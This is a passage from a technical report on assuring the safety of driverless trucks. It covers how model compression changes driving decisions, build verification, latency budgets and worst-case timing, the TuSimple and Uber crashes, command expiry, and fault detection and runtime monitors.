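The processor can also change a model's predictions. Shin ran the same INT8 model file on several processors and compared 1,000 predictions. Processors that used the same integer kernels agreed on all of them, while those that used different kernels agreed on 958 to 965. The 32-bit version gave identical predictions wherever Shin measured it. Results from a workstation therefore may not hold on the truck's computer, and two redundant computers of different design may disagree even when neither is faulty.

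Shin also quantised a transformer-based detector. Its overall score fell from 0.42 to 0.24, and its score on small objects fell by 77 to 85%. The loss on small objects matters most for trucks, because a car 250 metres away is a small object in a camera image. On a Qualcomm accelerator, Shin's INT8 classifier dropped from 75% accuracy to 0.5%, yet it compiled and ran without any error message. Qualcomm's own quantisation tool restored accuracy to 73.5%. A team that tested only before conversion would have missed this collapse, which measuring accuracy on the device would have revealed at once.

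None of these models was driving. A driving model's outputs affect what it sees next, so a small error may fade or grow. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) followed a model that steers a small simulated car through each stage of compression. They ran every version eight times on each of five tasks, which ranged from following a lane to stopping for a sign among crossing pedestrians. They set the pass marks before seeing any results and did not attribute to compression any weaknesses that the original model already had.

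| Version | Tasks passed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original, converted to INT8 | 5 of 5 | |
| Pruned by 92% | 0 of 5 | Left the lane or ran the stop line |
| Pruned, then distilled on all five tasks | 5 of 5 | |
| The distilled model in 16-bit | 5 of 5 | |
| The distilled model in INT8 | 3 of 5 | Stopped at the line and did not move off again |
| The distilled model, retrained for INT8 | 3 of 5 | Drove through the stop line |

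Either INT8 failure would be serious in a truck, because the truck could block a junction or enter it without stopping. Engineers who judged each version by how closely it copied the original's actions would have preferred the one that ran the stop line to the one that stayed put, and would have rejected the unpruned INT8 version, which passed every test. The pruned network had only 6,210 parameters and the simulator is a toy, so the pass rates do not carry over to trucks. The method still applies, so each version has to drive the same scenarios as its predecessor, including ones where it must stop and set off again.

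Coarser rounding can reduce performance more. *Saliency-Aware Quantized Imitation Learning for Efficient Robotic Control* (2025) reports that 4-bit rounding cut a driving model's success rate in dense simulated traffic from 82% to 34%. Training the model with the rounding in place raised the success rate to 62%.

Larger models may be less affected by quantisation. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sped up a driving model with ten billion parameters nearly fivefold by quantising most of it and changing how it computes. The part that outputs the path stayed in 16-bit because it is the most sensitive to rounding. Quantisation alone raised the average error of the planned path from 1.56 to 1.57 metres. In 100 simulated clips, the model with all the changes had a collision rate of 0.15, against 0.19 for the original. It also left the road less often (0.32 against 0.41), but it was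 in the wrong lane more often (0.51 against 0.45).

Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the speed-up does not compromise safety, but four fewer collisions in 100 clips could be chance. The totals also don't show whether the faster model caused new collisions. It may have avoided four of the original's 19 collisions and caused none, or avoided ten and caused six new ones. Anyone making a safety case would need to know which happened.

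Robot experiments found similar differences in behavior. In *VLAQuantBench* (2026), a robot model's success on one group of tasks fell from 96% to 82% after its weights were rounded to 4 bits, a loss that an average over all groups can hide. *ASENA* (2026) found that a walking robot's converted navigation model picked the same first waypoint as the original in 90% of cases, but the same complete path in only 75%. *LoopQ* (2026) reported that task outcomes agreed on 90 to 99% of attempts across three kinds of chip.

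### Checking the build that will be installed

The checks below run from cheap to expensive, so that engineers find most faults before they need a truck.

Engineers begin by running the original and the converted model on the same recorded inputs and listing every decision that differs. It helps to run the same build twice first, because some software gives slightly different results from run to run, and engineers could mistake that variation for an effect of the conversion. The choice of inputs matters more than their number. Before converting anything, Rane picked the 200 images about which the original model was least certain. These exposed all 40 vision conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, and raised no false alarm on the exact conversions. A random 200 images missed two of the 40. A truck developer would want such a set for each class that matters, plus a fixed collection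 of rare objects, since a bad conversion can also change decisions about which the original was certain.

The next method is log replay, in which engineers feed recorded drives into the same model of computer that the truck carries, with the complete software installed and the data arriving at its original rate. Aurora replays recorded drives against new software versions, including moments when an operator took over, to see how the truck would have handled them. Replay works well for testing perception and the planner's first reaction. It becomes misleading after that, because if the new software brakes earlier, the recorded images still show the truck closing in at its old speed.

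In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the production computer to a simulator, which supplies artificial sensor signals and receives the computer's brake and steering commands. When the computer commands braking, the simulator slows the truck and updates the sensor signals to match. These tests catch integration faults such as a brake command in the wrong units or a sensor that starts up late. They provide weaker evidence about perception, because a model may respond differently to artificial images than to real ones.

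Engineers then repeat the replays with the computer hot and busy. Heat should not alter the arithmetic of a healthy chip, but a hot chip slows down to prevent damage and may miss deadlines. Delays can also change the software's decisions, because software that skips a late camera frame works from older information. Engineers therefore put the computer in a heated chamber, run every program it would run on the truck, including logging and the video link to remote assistants, and compare the decisions with those from the cool run. The test also needs the complete installation. In one of Shin's mistakes, a missing library file moved a model from the graphics processor to the main processor without warning, and each result took 11.83 milliseconds instead of 0.41.

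Even a correct build can produce wrong results if the hardware corrupts a number. Radiation, ageing or an unstable power supply can flip a single bit. In an 8-bit integer, flipping the top bit turns 3 into −125. In a 32-bit floating-point number, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. A simple range check catches the 39-digit number but can miss −125, which makes the smaller error more dangerous. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits in stored data, but it does not protect the circuits that do the arithmetic.

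To measure the effect of bit flips, engineers deliberately flip bits in weights, intermediate results and program instructions while the computer drives a simulated truck. They sort the outcomes into no effect, a fault that the system detected, and a silent failure, which is a wrong decision with no alarm. They judge the design by its rate of silent failures. The sample has to be large, because even 10,000 random flips without a silent failure could not rule out a rate of about 3 in 10,000. Engineers then have to combine that rate with an estimate of how often bits flip in service.

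All of this evidence applies only to one exact build, so the developer has to show that this build is on the truck. Aurora keeps version records for its own software, sensor firmware, third-party libraries, and the control units that come with the vehicle. It also signs its software cryptographically, and the truck checks the signature before activating an update. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) describes two related safeguards for onboard AI in general: secure boot, which checks signatures each time a computer starts, and remote attestation, which lets a distant server verify which software a device is running.

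A valid signature proves where a file came from, but not that the model was converted correctly. The version record should therefore also cover the converter, its settings, the compiler, the chip revision and the calibration images. Rane's repeated conversion shows that nobody could rebuild the same model without those images.

### When the software changes

Developers change their software constantly, so Torc, which develops driverless Freightliner trucks, continually updates its safety case. After a change, its engineers need to know which parts of the safety case are affected, what evidence to update and whether the old assumptions still hold. This requires recorded links from each claim to its requirements, from each requirement to the components that meet it, and from each component to its tests. Tracing a change along these links is called change impact analysis.

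Take the earlier invented claim that a loaded truck at night will stop for an unlit vehicle standing in its lane. Different changes would reopen different parts of it:

| Change | What it could alter | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Perception model retrained on new data | Detection, rare events, explanation | All the build checks, then the night tests on the track |
| Same weights, new compiler | Borderline decisions, timing | Output comparison, replay and timing, with track tests if decisions differ |
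| New logging program on the same computer | Timing | Load tests and replay |
| New camera | The input to every vision model | Nearly everything, after collecting new recordings |
| Different brake parts | Stopping distance | Braking tests, while the detection results stand |

The logging program shares a processor with driving software, but people readily approve such changes because logging has nothing to do with driving. Links drawn by hand will also miss some interactions. Suppose a new perception model detects vehicles on the shoulder sooner, but its detections flicker, and the planner was tuned for steadier ones. The truck may now brake for no reason, even though the new model scores better. The developer should therefore run a fixed set of whole-truck scenarios after every change, regardless of the analysis results.

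Installing an update brings its own risks, so the truck should activate new software only when parked and go back to the previous version if activation fails. The fleet will run two versions for a while, so the developer needs to know which version each truck ran on which day. Otherwise, the developer cannot tell which version caused an incident.

Software changes also make miles already driven less useful as evidence. If a fleet drives 100,000 miles a month and gets new software every six weeks, the company can advertise 2.4 million miles after two years, but no version will have driven more than 150,000. The total supports a claim about the current version only if the versions behave alike in the ways that matter to that claim.

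A reasonable rule is to stop counting old miles towards a claim once a change could have altered the behaviour the claim describes, and to count them again to the extent that tests show the behaviour stayed the same. Miles driven with the old perception model, for example, are still evidence of how long the steering motors last. The developer can make more of the old miles usable by replaying those drives through the new software. Where the new software makes the same decisions as the old, the original outcome is still informative, and where it doesn't, engineers can simulate what would have happened next.

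Replaying recordings tests new software only in situations that the old software got into. If the new planner follows other vehicles more closely, it will meet emergencies that appear in no recording, and a perfect replay score will not reveal them. Developers should therefore discount the miles driven with the old software more after a change in following distance or lane choice than after an improvement in sign recognition.

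Aurora's published total of driverless miles predates its second-generation trucks, so those miles are evidence about the new trucks only for what the two generations share. For everything else, Aurora has to show that the new trucks behave like the old ones or start a new count of driverless miles.

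## Showing that decisions arrive in time

A new build can make the same decisions as the tested one but make them too late. The end-to-end latency, from event to braking, depends on the sensors, the messages between programs, the processors and the brakes. A change to any of these can increase the latency without changing the decisions. Comparing outputs will not reveal the delay, so the developer has to time the whole chain on the truck.

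### What a tenth of a second costs

At 65 mph (29.1 metres a second), a truck that can brake at 4 metres per second squared, the dry-road figure assumed earlier, needs about 106 metres to stop. (The distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration.)

Suppose the truck would just have stopped behind a standing car, but it starts braking 0.3 seconds late. It reaches the car with 8.7 metres of braking still to do. Its speed at that point is the square root of twice the deceleration times those 8.7 metres, which comes to 8.4 metres a second, or about 19 mph. Other delays work out as follows:

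| Delay | Extra distance | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.9 m | 11 mph |
| 0.3 s | 8.7 m | 19 mph |
| 0.5 s | 14.5 m | 24 mph |
| 1.0 s | 29.1 m | 34 mph |

The first tenth of a second of delay matters most, because it turns a stop into a collision at 11 mph. Even the lower impact speeds are serious in a truck, because a loaded tractor-trailer with twenty times the mass of a car has as much kinetic energy at 19 mph as the car has at more than 80 mph.

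### Dividing up two seconds

The worked claim about an unlit vehicle allowed two seconds between the vehicle coming into clear view and the brakes taking hold. A latency budget divides that time among the stages, so that each team knows how much it may use. The figures in this one are invented:

| Stage | Usual time (ms) | Limit (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors capture a complete frame | 50 | 100 |
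| Messages carry data between programs | 20 | 60 |
| Perception detects the vehicle | 80 | 150 |
| Tracking confirms it over further frames | 300 | 400 |
| Results wait for the next program to start | 60 | 130 |
| Prediction and planning choose to brake | 100 | 200 |
| Control software sends the brake command | 20 | 50 |
| Air pressure builds up in the brakes | 350 | 600 |
| Total | 980 | 1,690 |

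The limits leave 310 milliseconds in reserve. Adding the limits up assumes that every stage is at its slowest at once. This is less cautious than it may look, because most of the stages share a computer and a crowded scene can slow several of them together.

Perception, prediction and planning take only 350 of the 1,690 milliseconds, so a computer twice as fast would save at most 175. Tracking and the brakes take 1,000. The tracking software waits for more frames because a truck that reacted to a single frame would brake for objects that aren't there. A heavy truck's air brakes respond later than a car's hydraulic brakes because the compressed air has to travel to the back of the trailer. Teams that build the driving software can easily leave both delays out of the budget because neither is computing time.

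Data can also be delayed while it waits for the next program to start, which is easily forgotten. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes a typical set-up of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in which one timer starts part of the perception software every 100 milliseconds and another starts the control software every 30. Data that arrives just after a timer has fired waits for it to fire again. A detection could be delayed by up to 130 milliseconds this way even if every program met its own deadline, which is why Yano and Azumi treat timing as a property of the whole chain.

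Latency measurements also need to include the time the sensor takes to capture the scene. A lidar that turns ten times a second takes 100 milliseconds to complete a frame, so the oldest points are already 100 milliseconds old when the software receives them. If the software stamps the frame with its arrival time, the log omits this delay. Engineers can measure the full delay by triggering an event in front of the truck at a known moment, such as a target swinging into the lane, and recording when pressure rises in the rearmost brakes.

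### What engineers have measured

He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed a Level 4 vehicle running Autoware. The vehicle took 521.91 milliseconds on average to get from perception to a decision, including 369.45 milliseconds to pass messages between programs. The messaging software, ROS 2, converts each sensor frame, such as a lidar frame of 115,200 points, into a standard format, copies it and converts it back for the receiving program.

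He and Shi let the programs share memory directly, which cut the average to 290.26 milliseconds. They calculated that this shortened the stopping distance by 4.14 metres at 40 mph. At 65 mph, the reduction would be 6.7 metres. The perception and planning algorithms did not change, so a developer who timed only the models would have missed the largest delay.

The order in which a computer runs its programs also affects whether decisions arrive in time. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) describes a simulated version of Autoware on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. With the default ROS 2 scheduler, data took 2.6 times as long to get from the lidars to the collision check as with a scheduler based on classical real-time methods.

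Neither result includes a heavy truck's brakes. He and Shi's sensor software also timestamped frames just before sending them, not when the sensor captured the scene. A published figure may also cover only one route through the software. *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software* (2024) reports end-to-end latency for one of many chains of Autoware programs. It usefully separates the time data spends travelling between programs from the time it spends waiting inside them. For a safety case, engineers would have to make these measurements for every chain that can lead to braking or steering, since any one they pick may not be the slowest.

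### Why the average hides the danger

A truck that runs ten planning cycles a second completes a million cycles in about 28 hours of driving. If one cycle in a million overruns its deadline, a fleet of 200 trucks that each drive 20 hours a day will have about 144 overruns a day.

The average cycle time would not reveal rare slow cycles. One cycle that takes a full second instead of 80 milliseconds raises the average over a million cycles by less than a thousandth of a millisecond. A percentile is better, but it has to be very high. If the 99th percentile is 100 milliseconds, one cycle in a hundred takes longer than that, or one every ten seconds at ten cycles per second.

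Most of the 144 overruns would do no harm, because the road ahead is usually clear and the truck can follow its previous plan for another tenth of a second. The dangerous overruns are those that happen during an emergency. Suppose each truck has to brake hard once every 100 hours, and ten planning cycles are critical each time. The fleet then has 40 emergencies and 400 critical cycles a day. If overruns happen at random, one will fall in a critical cycle about once every seven years.

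But emergencies tend to happen in crowded scenes, which also give the computer more to process. If an overrun is a thousand times as likely in those 400 cycles, one will occur in a critical cycle every two or three days. The fleet's overall overrun rate would barely change, because it runs 144 million cycles a day. The developer therefore needs to report overruns by type of scene. It also needs to count how many occur in a row, because ten consecutive overruns leave the truck without a new plan for a second, rather than the tenth of a second lost to an isolated one.

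### Estimating the slowest cycle

A program's worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest it can take to run on given hardware. Engineers can calculate a bound on it, measure it, or estimate it statistically.

Analysts calculate a bound on a program's running time by working through every path it could take and adding up the longest possible time for each instruction. This works well for a brake controller on a simple chip. It is much harder on the computers that run learned models, partly because of caches, small, fast memories that hold recently used data. In round numbers, reading from a cache might take 2 nanoseconds and reading from main memory 100. A million reads would then take 2 milliseconds if all the data were in the cache and 100 if none were. An analyst who cannot prove what the cache will contain has to assume the longer time, so the bound may be far longer than the program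 ever takes on the truck.

Other programs can delay decisions further by pushing data out of a shared cache or occupying the connection to main memory. The graphics processor is usually shared too, so a perception model may have to wait for another model or a video encoder to finish. Chip makers publish little about how their processors schedule these jobs. Yano and Azumi conclude that a single fixed time bound becomes too pessimistic to be useful.

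The alternative is to run the software for a long time and add a safety margin to the slowest cycle time. Yano and Azumi warn that this estimate can fall below the true worst case. Nobody knows how large the margin should be, because the test may never have combined a traffic jam with a hot processor and a full logging queue. Three million cycles without an overrun, or about 83 hours of driving, would support an overrun rate below one in a million cycles with 95% confidence, but only if overruns are independent and the fleet drives in similar conditions to the test.

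Statistical methods can estimate cycle times longer than any observed in testing. Engineers split a long test into blocks, take the slowest cycle from each, fit a curve to those values and extend it. The extended curve gives a time that the program should exceed only once in, say, a billion cycles, which researchers call a probabilistic worst-case execution time (WCET). The developer can choose the rate to match what the safety goal tolerates, but the curve describes only the conditions in the test.

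Traffic is the main difficulty in showing that decisions arrive in time, because perception can take longer when there are more objects to process. Suppose it takes 40 milliseconds plus half a millisecond for each object. It then takes 60 milliseconds on an open road with 40 objects and 140 milliseconds in a jam with 200. A curve fitted to open-road data might put the chance of perception taking 140 milliseconds below one in a billion per cycle, but it would take that long in every cycle of the jam.

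Yano and Azumi argue that engineers should calculate the part of the run time that depends on the scene and use probability only for the variation that remains. They describe building a model that does this as an open problem. In the invented case, though, the calculation is simple. Without the remaining variation, perception stays within its 150 milliseconds for up to 220 objects. The developer therefore has to show either that the truck will never encounter more than 220 or that the software processes the objects near the truck's path first.

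Developers can also make run times less variable. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes software from the Technical University of Munich in which engineers isolate time-critical tasks so that nothing interrupts them. The engineers also continuously monitor execution times and end-to-end latency, which shows where the bottlenecks are.

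None of this rules out a missed deadline, and Yano and Azumi say that absolute guarantees are impractical on such hardware. The truck therefore needs a fallback, such as a controlled stop, that runs on time even when the main software does not. It also helps if a monitor can predict a miss and start the fallback early, for example when perception has completed only a third of its steps 100 milliseconds into a 150-millisecond limit.

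### Large driving models on vehicle computers

Vision-language models may still be too slow for real-time use. Vision-language-action models are versions that produce a path for the vehicle, and some write out their reasoning first. World-action models also predict how the scene will develop.

*Trailblazer-F* (2026) presents a method for speeding up world-action models and applies it to two, SimWAM and DriveWAM. It reports times measured on a computer mounted in a vehicle, an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, whereas most other published times come from hardware that trucks don't carry. The table below shows how long each model takes to produce a path and how far a truck at 65 mph would travel in that time. Sensor and braking delays would add to these times.

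| Model | Computer | Original or slower version | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimWAM | Orin, in a vehicle | 1,710 ms (50 m) | 870 ms (25 m) |
| DriveWAM | Orin, in a vehicle | 5,105 ms (148 m) | 3,733 ms (108 m) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Workstation graphics card | 717 ms (21 m) | 151 ms (4 m) |
| *MindDrive* | Data-centre processor | 540 ms (16 m) | |
| *AutoMoT* | Not specified | 117 ms (3 m) | 37 ms (1 m) |

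The data-centre figure comes from *MindDrive* (2025), where processing the images takes about 400 of the 540 milliseconds. The Alpamayo figures come from Li and colleagues, whose faster version gave mixed driving results, as described earlier. On the vehicle computer, even the faster DriveWAM is so slow that the truck would travel farther than its dry-road stopping distance before the model produced a path.

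Newer vehicle computers are faster than the Orin but still much slower than desktop cards. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates the gap for a model that steers a rover. For each part of the model, it calculates the time needed to do the arithmetic and the time needed to move the data, then adds up the longer of the two. This gives a theoretical minimum of 108 milliseconds on a desktop card and 340 on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor. By the paper's figures, the Thor has slightly more computing power, but it moves only 273 gigabytes a second to and from memory, compared with the desktop card's 1,792. Actual times will be longer, since the desktop card took 225 milliseconds in practice.

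Slow memory especially delays models that reason in words. A hypothetical model with ten billion 16-bit weights occupies 20 gigabytes, which the Thor would take 73 milliseconds to read once. The model normally has to reread its weights for each word or part of a word it writes, so writing 20 of them would take about a second and a half. Storing the weights with fewer bits would shorten this but could change the model's decisions.

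*AutoMoT* (2026) avoids part of the delay by running the reasoning less often than the driving. The model updates its path every 37 milliseconds and reuses the latest reasoning until new reasoning is ready. This is a sensible design, but the reasoning behind a path can be older than 37 milliseconds, so the safety case would need a separate limit on its age.

*SlackDrive* (2026) instead varies how much computation the model does in each cycle, to stay within a time limit as the processor's condition changes. The developer would then have to test every level of computation, because the truck may be using the lowest one when an emergency begins.

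*Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026) includes tests in a real vehicle alongside Autoware, but still describes the computing time of large driving models as a major bottleneck. On present evidence, such a model could help a truck choose a lane or interpret an unusual scene several seconds ahead, but a faster system would have to control the brakes.

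### A command two and a half minutes old

A fast computer can still act on old information. On 6 April 2022, a truck with technology from TuSimple, then a leading developer of autonomous trucks, was travelling on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona. When the safety driver and test engineer aboard tried to engage the ADS, the truck swerved left and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt.

The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) quotes from an internal TuSimple report on the cause of the accident. Someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it, and the truck carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old, which the system should have erased. At 65 mph, the truck would have covered 2.7 miles in that time.

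TuSimple called the crash human error. In its report to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022), the company said that the computer had not been initialised and that nobody should have tried to activate the system. It also said that the safety driver took over the steering and that the damage was limited to a scuffed tyre and a broken radar unit. FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe* reports that TuSimple's chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, told analysts that he took responsibility and that the flaw was correctable.

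TuSimple grounded its fleet and changed the software so that nobody could engage the system unless it was fully functional. The company later announced that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, had closed its investigation without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened one (TuSimple, 2023).

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Wall Street Journal that it was misleading to blame the whole crash on human error, and they are right. People will sometimes press a button at the wrong moment, and the design has to allow for that. The researchers named three missing safeguards. A driver should be unable to engage a system that is not working, the truck should ignore commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old, and it should never turn so sharply at 65 mph. TuSimple's fix, as reported, provides the first safeguard. That would have prevented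 this crash, but it would not stop a command from going stale while the system was running.

An expiry time on each command would prevent the truck from acting on an old one. The sender stamps the command with the time after which it is no longer valid, and the steering or brake controller rejects it from then on. The receiver should make this check because the sender may have failed. The right limit depends on the design. In Autoware, where the control software runs every 30 milliseconds, a 20-millisecond limit would make each command expire before its replacement arrived. A 100-millisecond limit would tolerate a few missed cycles, during which the truck travels 2.9 metres, and would still have rejected a command that was two and a half minutes old.

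Expiry works only if timestamps show how old the underlying sensor data is. If a program issues a new command based on an old detection, the command will look new. Each result, through to the brake command, should therefore carry the capture time of the oldest sensor data used to produce it. The clocks on the sensors and computers also have to agree. If the software combines camera and lidar frames captured 50 milliseconds apart, a car passing at 29 metres a second will appear in two places about 1.5 metres apart.

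In He and Shi's shared-memory design, each frame has a sequence number, so a program can check whether it has already used that frame. New frames overwrite old ones instead of queuing behind them, because a car's latest position matters more than a complete history. The programs that supply the data also send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and a program can raise an alarm if the latest timestamp is too old.

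A watchdog applies the same idea to whole computers. It is a timer, ideally on separate hardware, that triggers a fallback if the driving software fails to reset it in time. The reset has to come from the program that does the driving. If a small background task sends it instead, the planner can hang without triggering the fallback. A frozen camera can also keep sending the same picture with new timestamps, so the software has to compare the contents too. Engineers can test all this by feeding the truck old commands, repeated frames and a slightly wrong clock, and checking that it rejects them.

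### Plans that keep changing

Even when every plan is on time and based on current data, the truck may not respond effectively to a hazard, because successive plans can conflict. In a hypothetical example, a truck travelling at 65 mph detects a stopped car in its lane 150 metres ahead. For 1.5 seconds, the planner switches between braking and changing lanes every 0.2 seconds, as the predicted gap in the next lane opens and closes. The brakes need 0.35 seconds to build up pressure, so they hardly slow the truck before the planner releases them.

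When the planner finally selects braking, the truck is 106 metres from the car, just enough distance to stop if the brakes took hold at once. The brakes take time to engage, so the truck hits the car at about 19 mph. Either plan might have avoided the collision if the truck had kept to it.

The usual remedy is to make the planner keep its current manoeuvre unless a new one is clearly better or the current one becomes unsafe. If this preference is too strong, the truck responds slowly when the situation really changes. It is safer to make emergency braking easy to start and harder to cancel. In replays and simulations, engineers can count how often the planner reverses its decision and measure the time from first detection to sustained braking, since a log of cycle times would not reveal the problem in the invented case.

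The best-documented example of such a delay involves a car, since no truck crash offers comparable records. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, reconstructed what the software did. The NTSB's final report gives this sequence:

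| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Stationary and travelling along the next lane, by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
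| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around her no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

In Tempe, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and reported no faults during the trip. But each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it could not tell that she was crossing the road, so it treated her as stationary or assumed that she was following the lane. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The truck in Tucson also mishandled stored information, by keeping a command that it should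 have erased.

Uber had also restricted emergency braking in two ways. First, when the software recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television programme. Second, after the pause, the software was not allowed to brake hard merely to soften a collision it could no longer prevent.

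The other delay came from a limit of 5 metres per second cubed on how quickly braking could increase. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the software's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, but only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once under this limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. A latency budget should therefore include confirmation periods and limits on braking, because they are design choices, as the processor is.

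After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed and removed the one-second pause. The company simulated the crash with its new software and told the NTSB that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Unnecessary hard braking is much more dangerous on a motorway, so a truck developer cannot simply copy these changes.

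A truck can brake gently while it confirms a hazard. Suppose confirmation takes one second. If the truck holds its speed for that second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stops after about 135 metres. If it instead brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared during that second and then at 4, it stops after about 123 metres, and a false alarm slows it by only 3 mph.

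## Detecting failure and bringing the truck to a safe state

The choice between acting early and confirming the problem first also arises when something in the truck fails. With nobody in the cab, the ADS has to detect the fault, diagnose it, choose a response, carry out the manoeuvre and reach a minimal risk condition. A mistake at any stage can let a minor fault cause a crash, or leave the truck stopped beside fast traffic because of a false alarm.

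### From fault to standstill

According to Aurora, the Fault Management System in its trucks keeps a virtual checklist of health checks that must all pass for normal driving, and any failed check counts as a fault. The system assesses the fault's severity and the state of the rest of the truck, and starts a response that engineers defined in advance. The planner then plots a path to a safe stop. The industry calls the drive to that stop a minimal risk manoeuvre.

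Where the truck stops depends on what still works. If possible, Aurora's trucks head for a "preferred pullover", a place the company has picked beforehand on a frontage road just off the highway. A truck there is less likely to be hit and easier to recover. The next best place is usually the shoulder, and the last resort is the lane.

If the fault clears before the truck gets to the preferred pullover, the truck continues on its route. If it clears after the truck has stopped, a remote specialist has to approve the restart. A loose connector can fail, recover and fail again a mile later, so a developer should count how often a fault comes back and make the truck stop after the second or third time, even if every check has passed again.

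Aurora's safety report gives no times for these stages, but a developer can work out a time limit from the hazard. ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the time between a fault and the harm it could cause. The truck has to bring the fault under control within that interval.

Suppose a truck at 65 mph enters a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, and its steering controller freezes with the wheels straight. The truck has about half a metre between its side and the lane marking. It drifts outwards by the square of the distance travelled, divided by twice the radius, so it crosses the marking after 33 metres, or 1.1 seconds. The next table sets invented times for this fault beside those for a slower one:

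| Stage | Steering controller freezes | Long-range lidar dies |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100 ms | 300 ms |
| Diagnosis | 100 ms | 1 s |
| Choice of response | 50 ms | 200 ms |
| First action | Backup controller turns the wheels: 250 ms | Truck slows from 65 to 40 mph: 5 s |
| Minimal risk condition | On the shoulder after 40 s | At a preferred pullover after 5 minutes |

The backup turns the wheels half a second after the fault, when the truck has drifted about 11 centimetres, so there is no time to check the fault again first. The lidar fault leaves time to check whether the sensor has failed or is just dirty, and Aurora's trucks can clean a lens in a fraction of a second with air and washer fluid. Even so, the truck should start slowing before the diagnosis is complete, because its sensing range is already too short for its speed.

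### What runtime monitors can miss

A runtime monitor is a separate onboard system that checks the driving software and can trigger a safer response. Developers combine several kinds because each misses different failures.

Health checks are the simplest way to detect failure. They test whether a voltage is in range, a sensor is sending data, or the steering has moved to the commanded angle. They detect broken parts well, but they miss parts that are working but aren't good enough for the task, as in the Tempe crash, where Uber's car reported no faults.

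False alarms add up because the checks run so often. In a hypothetical case, a truck runs 500 checks ten times a second, and each check wrongly fails once in a billion runs. That produces a false alarm about every 56 hours. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 20 hours a day, would have about 72 false alarms a day, and some of those would make a healthy truck pull over onto the shoulder. Waiting for three failures in a row would remove nearly all of them if the errors were random, but it would add 200 milliseconds to detection, and the frozen steering allows only 100 milliseconds in total.

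Other monitors detect when the truck reaches the edge of its ODD, so they need limits that the truck can measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) shows what such limits could look like for a self-parking car. It classes rain as light below 2.5 millimetres an hour and heavy from 7.7 millimetres an hour, and sorts fog into five grades by visibility.

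Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also let an algorithm refine the limits using simulated drives. Two of the resulting rules put fast driving in heavy rain inside the ODD when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres, but outside it when visibility is better. This looks like a quirk of the simulated data, so an engineer should review any learned limit before a truck relies on it.

An ODD monitor misses conditions that no sensor measures, such as ice on a bridge the truck has not reached, and conditions that its designers did not list. Aurora says it uses various triggers to catch situations for which it has set no restriction, but it does not name the triggers. False alarms can affect many trucks at once. If the rain limit is slightly too strict, one storm could send every truck on the route to the shoulder within minutes, in poor visibility.

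Uncertainty estimates are meant to detect when the model is likely to be wrong. One method runs several versions of a model and measures how much they disagree. Another measures how much the current image differs from the training data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also account for the car's surroundings. They trace each hazard to measurable conditions such as fog or low light, then combine those conditions with evidence about the model and its data in a Bayesian network (a map of how each factor changes the probability of the others). As the car drives, the network uses the measured conditions to estimate how likely the detector is to be working correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

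The dangerous errors are those a model makes with high confidence. Several versions of a model trained on the same data may all miss the same unlit trailer and classify the road as empty, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. Confidence scores for detected objects don't help either, because a missed object has no score.

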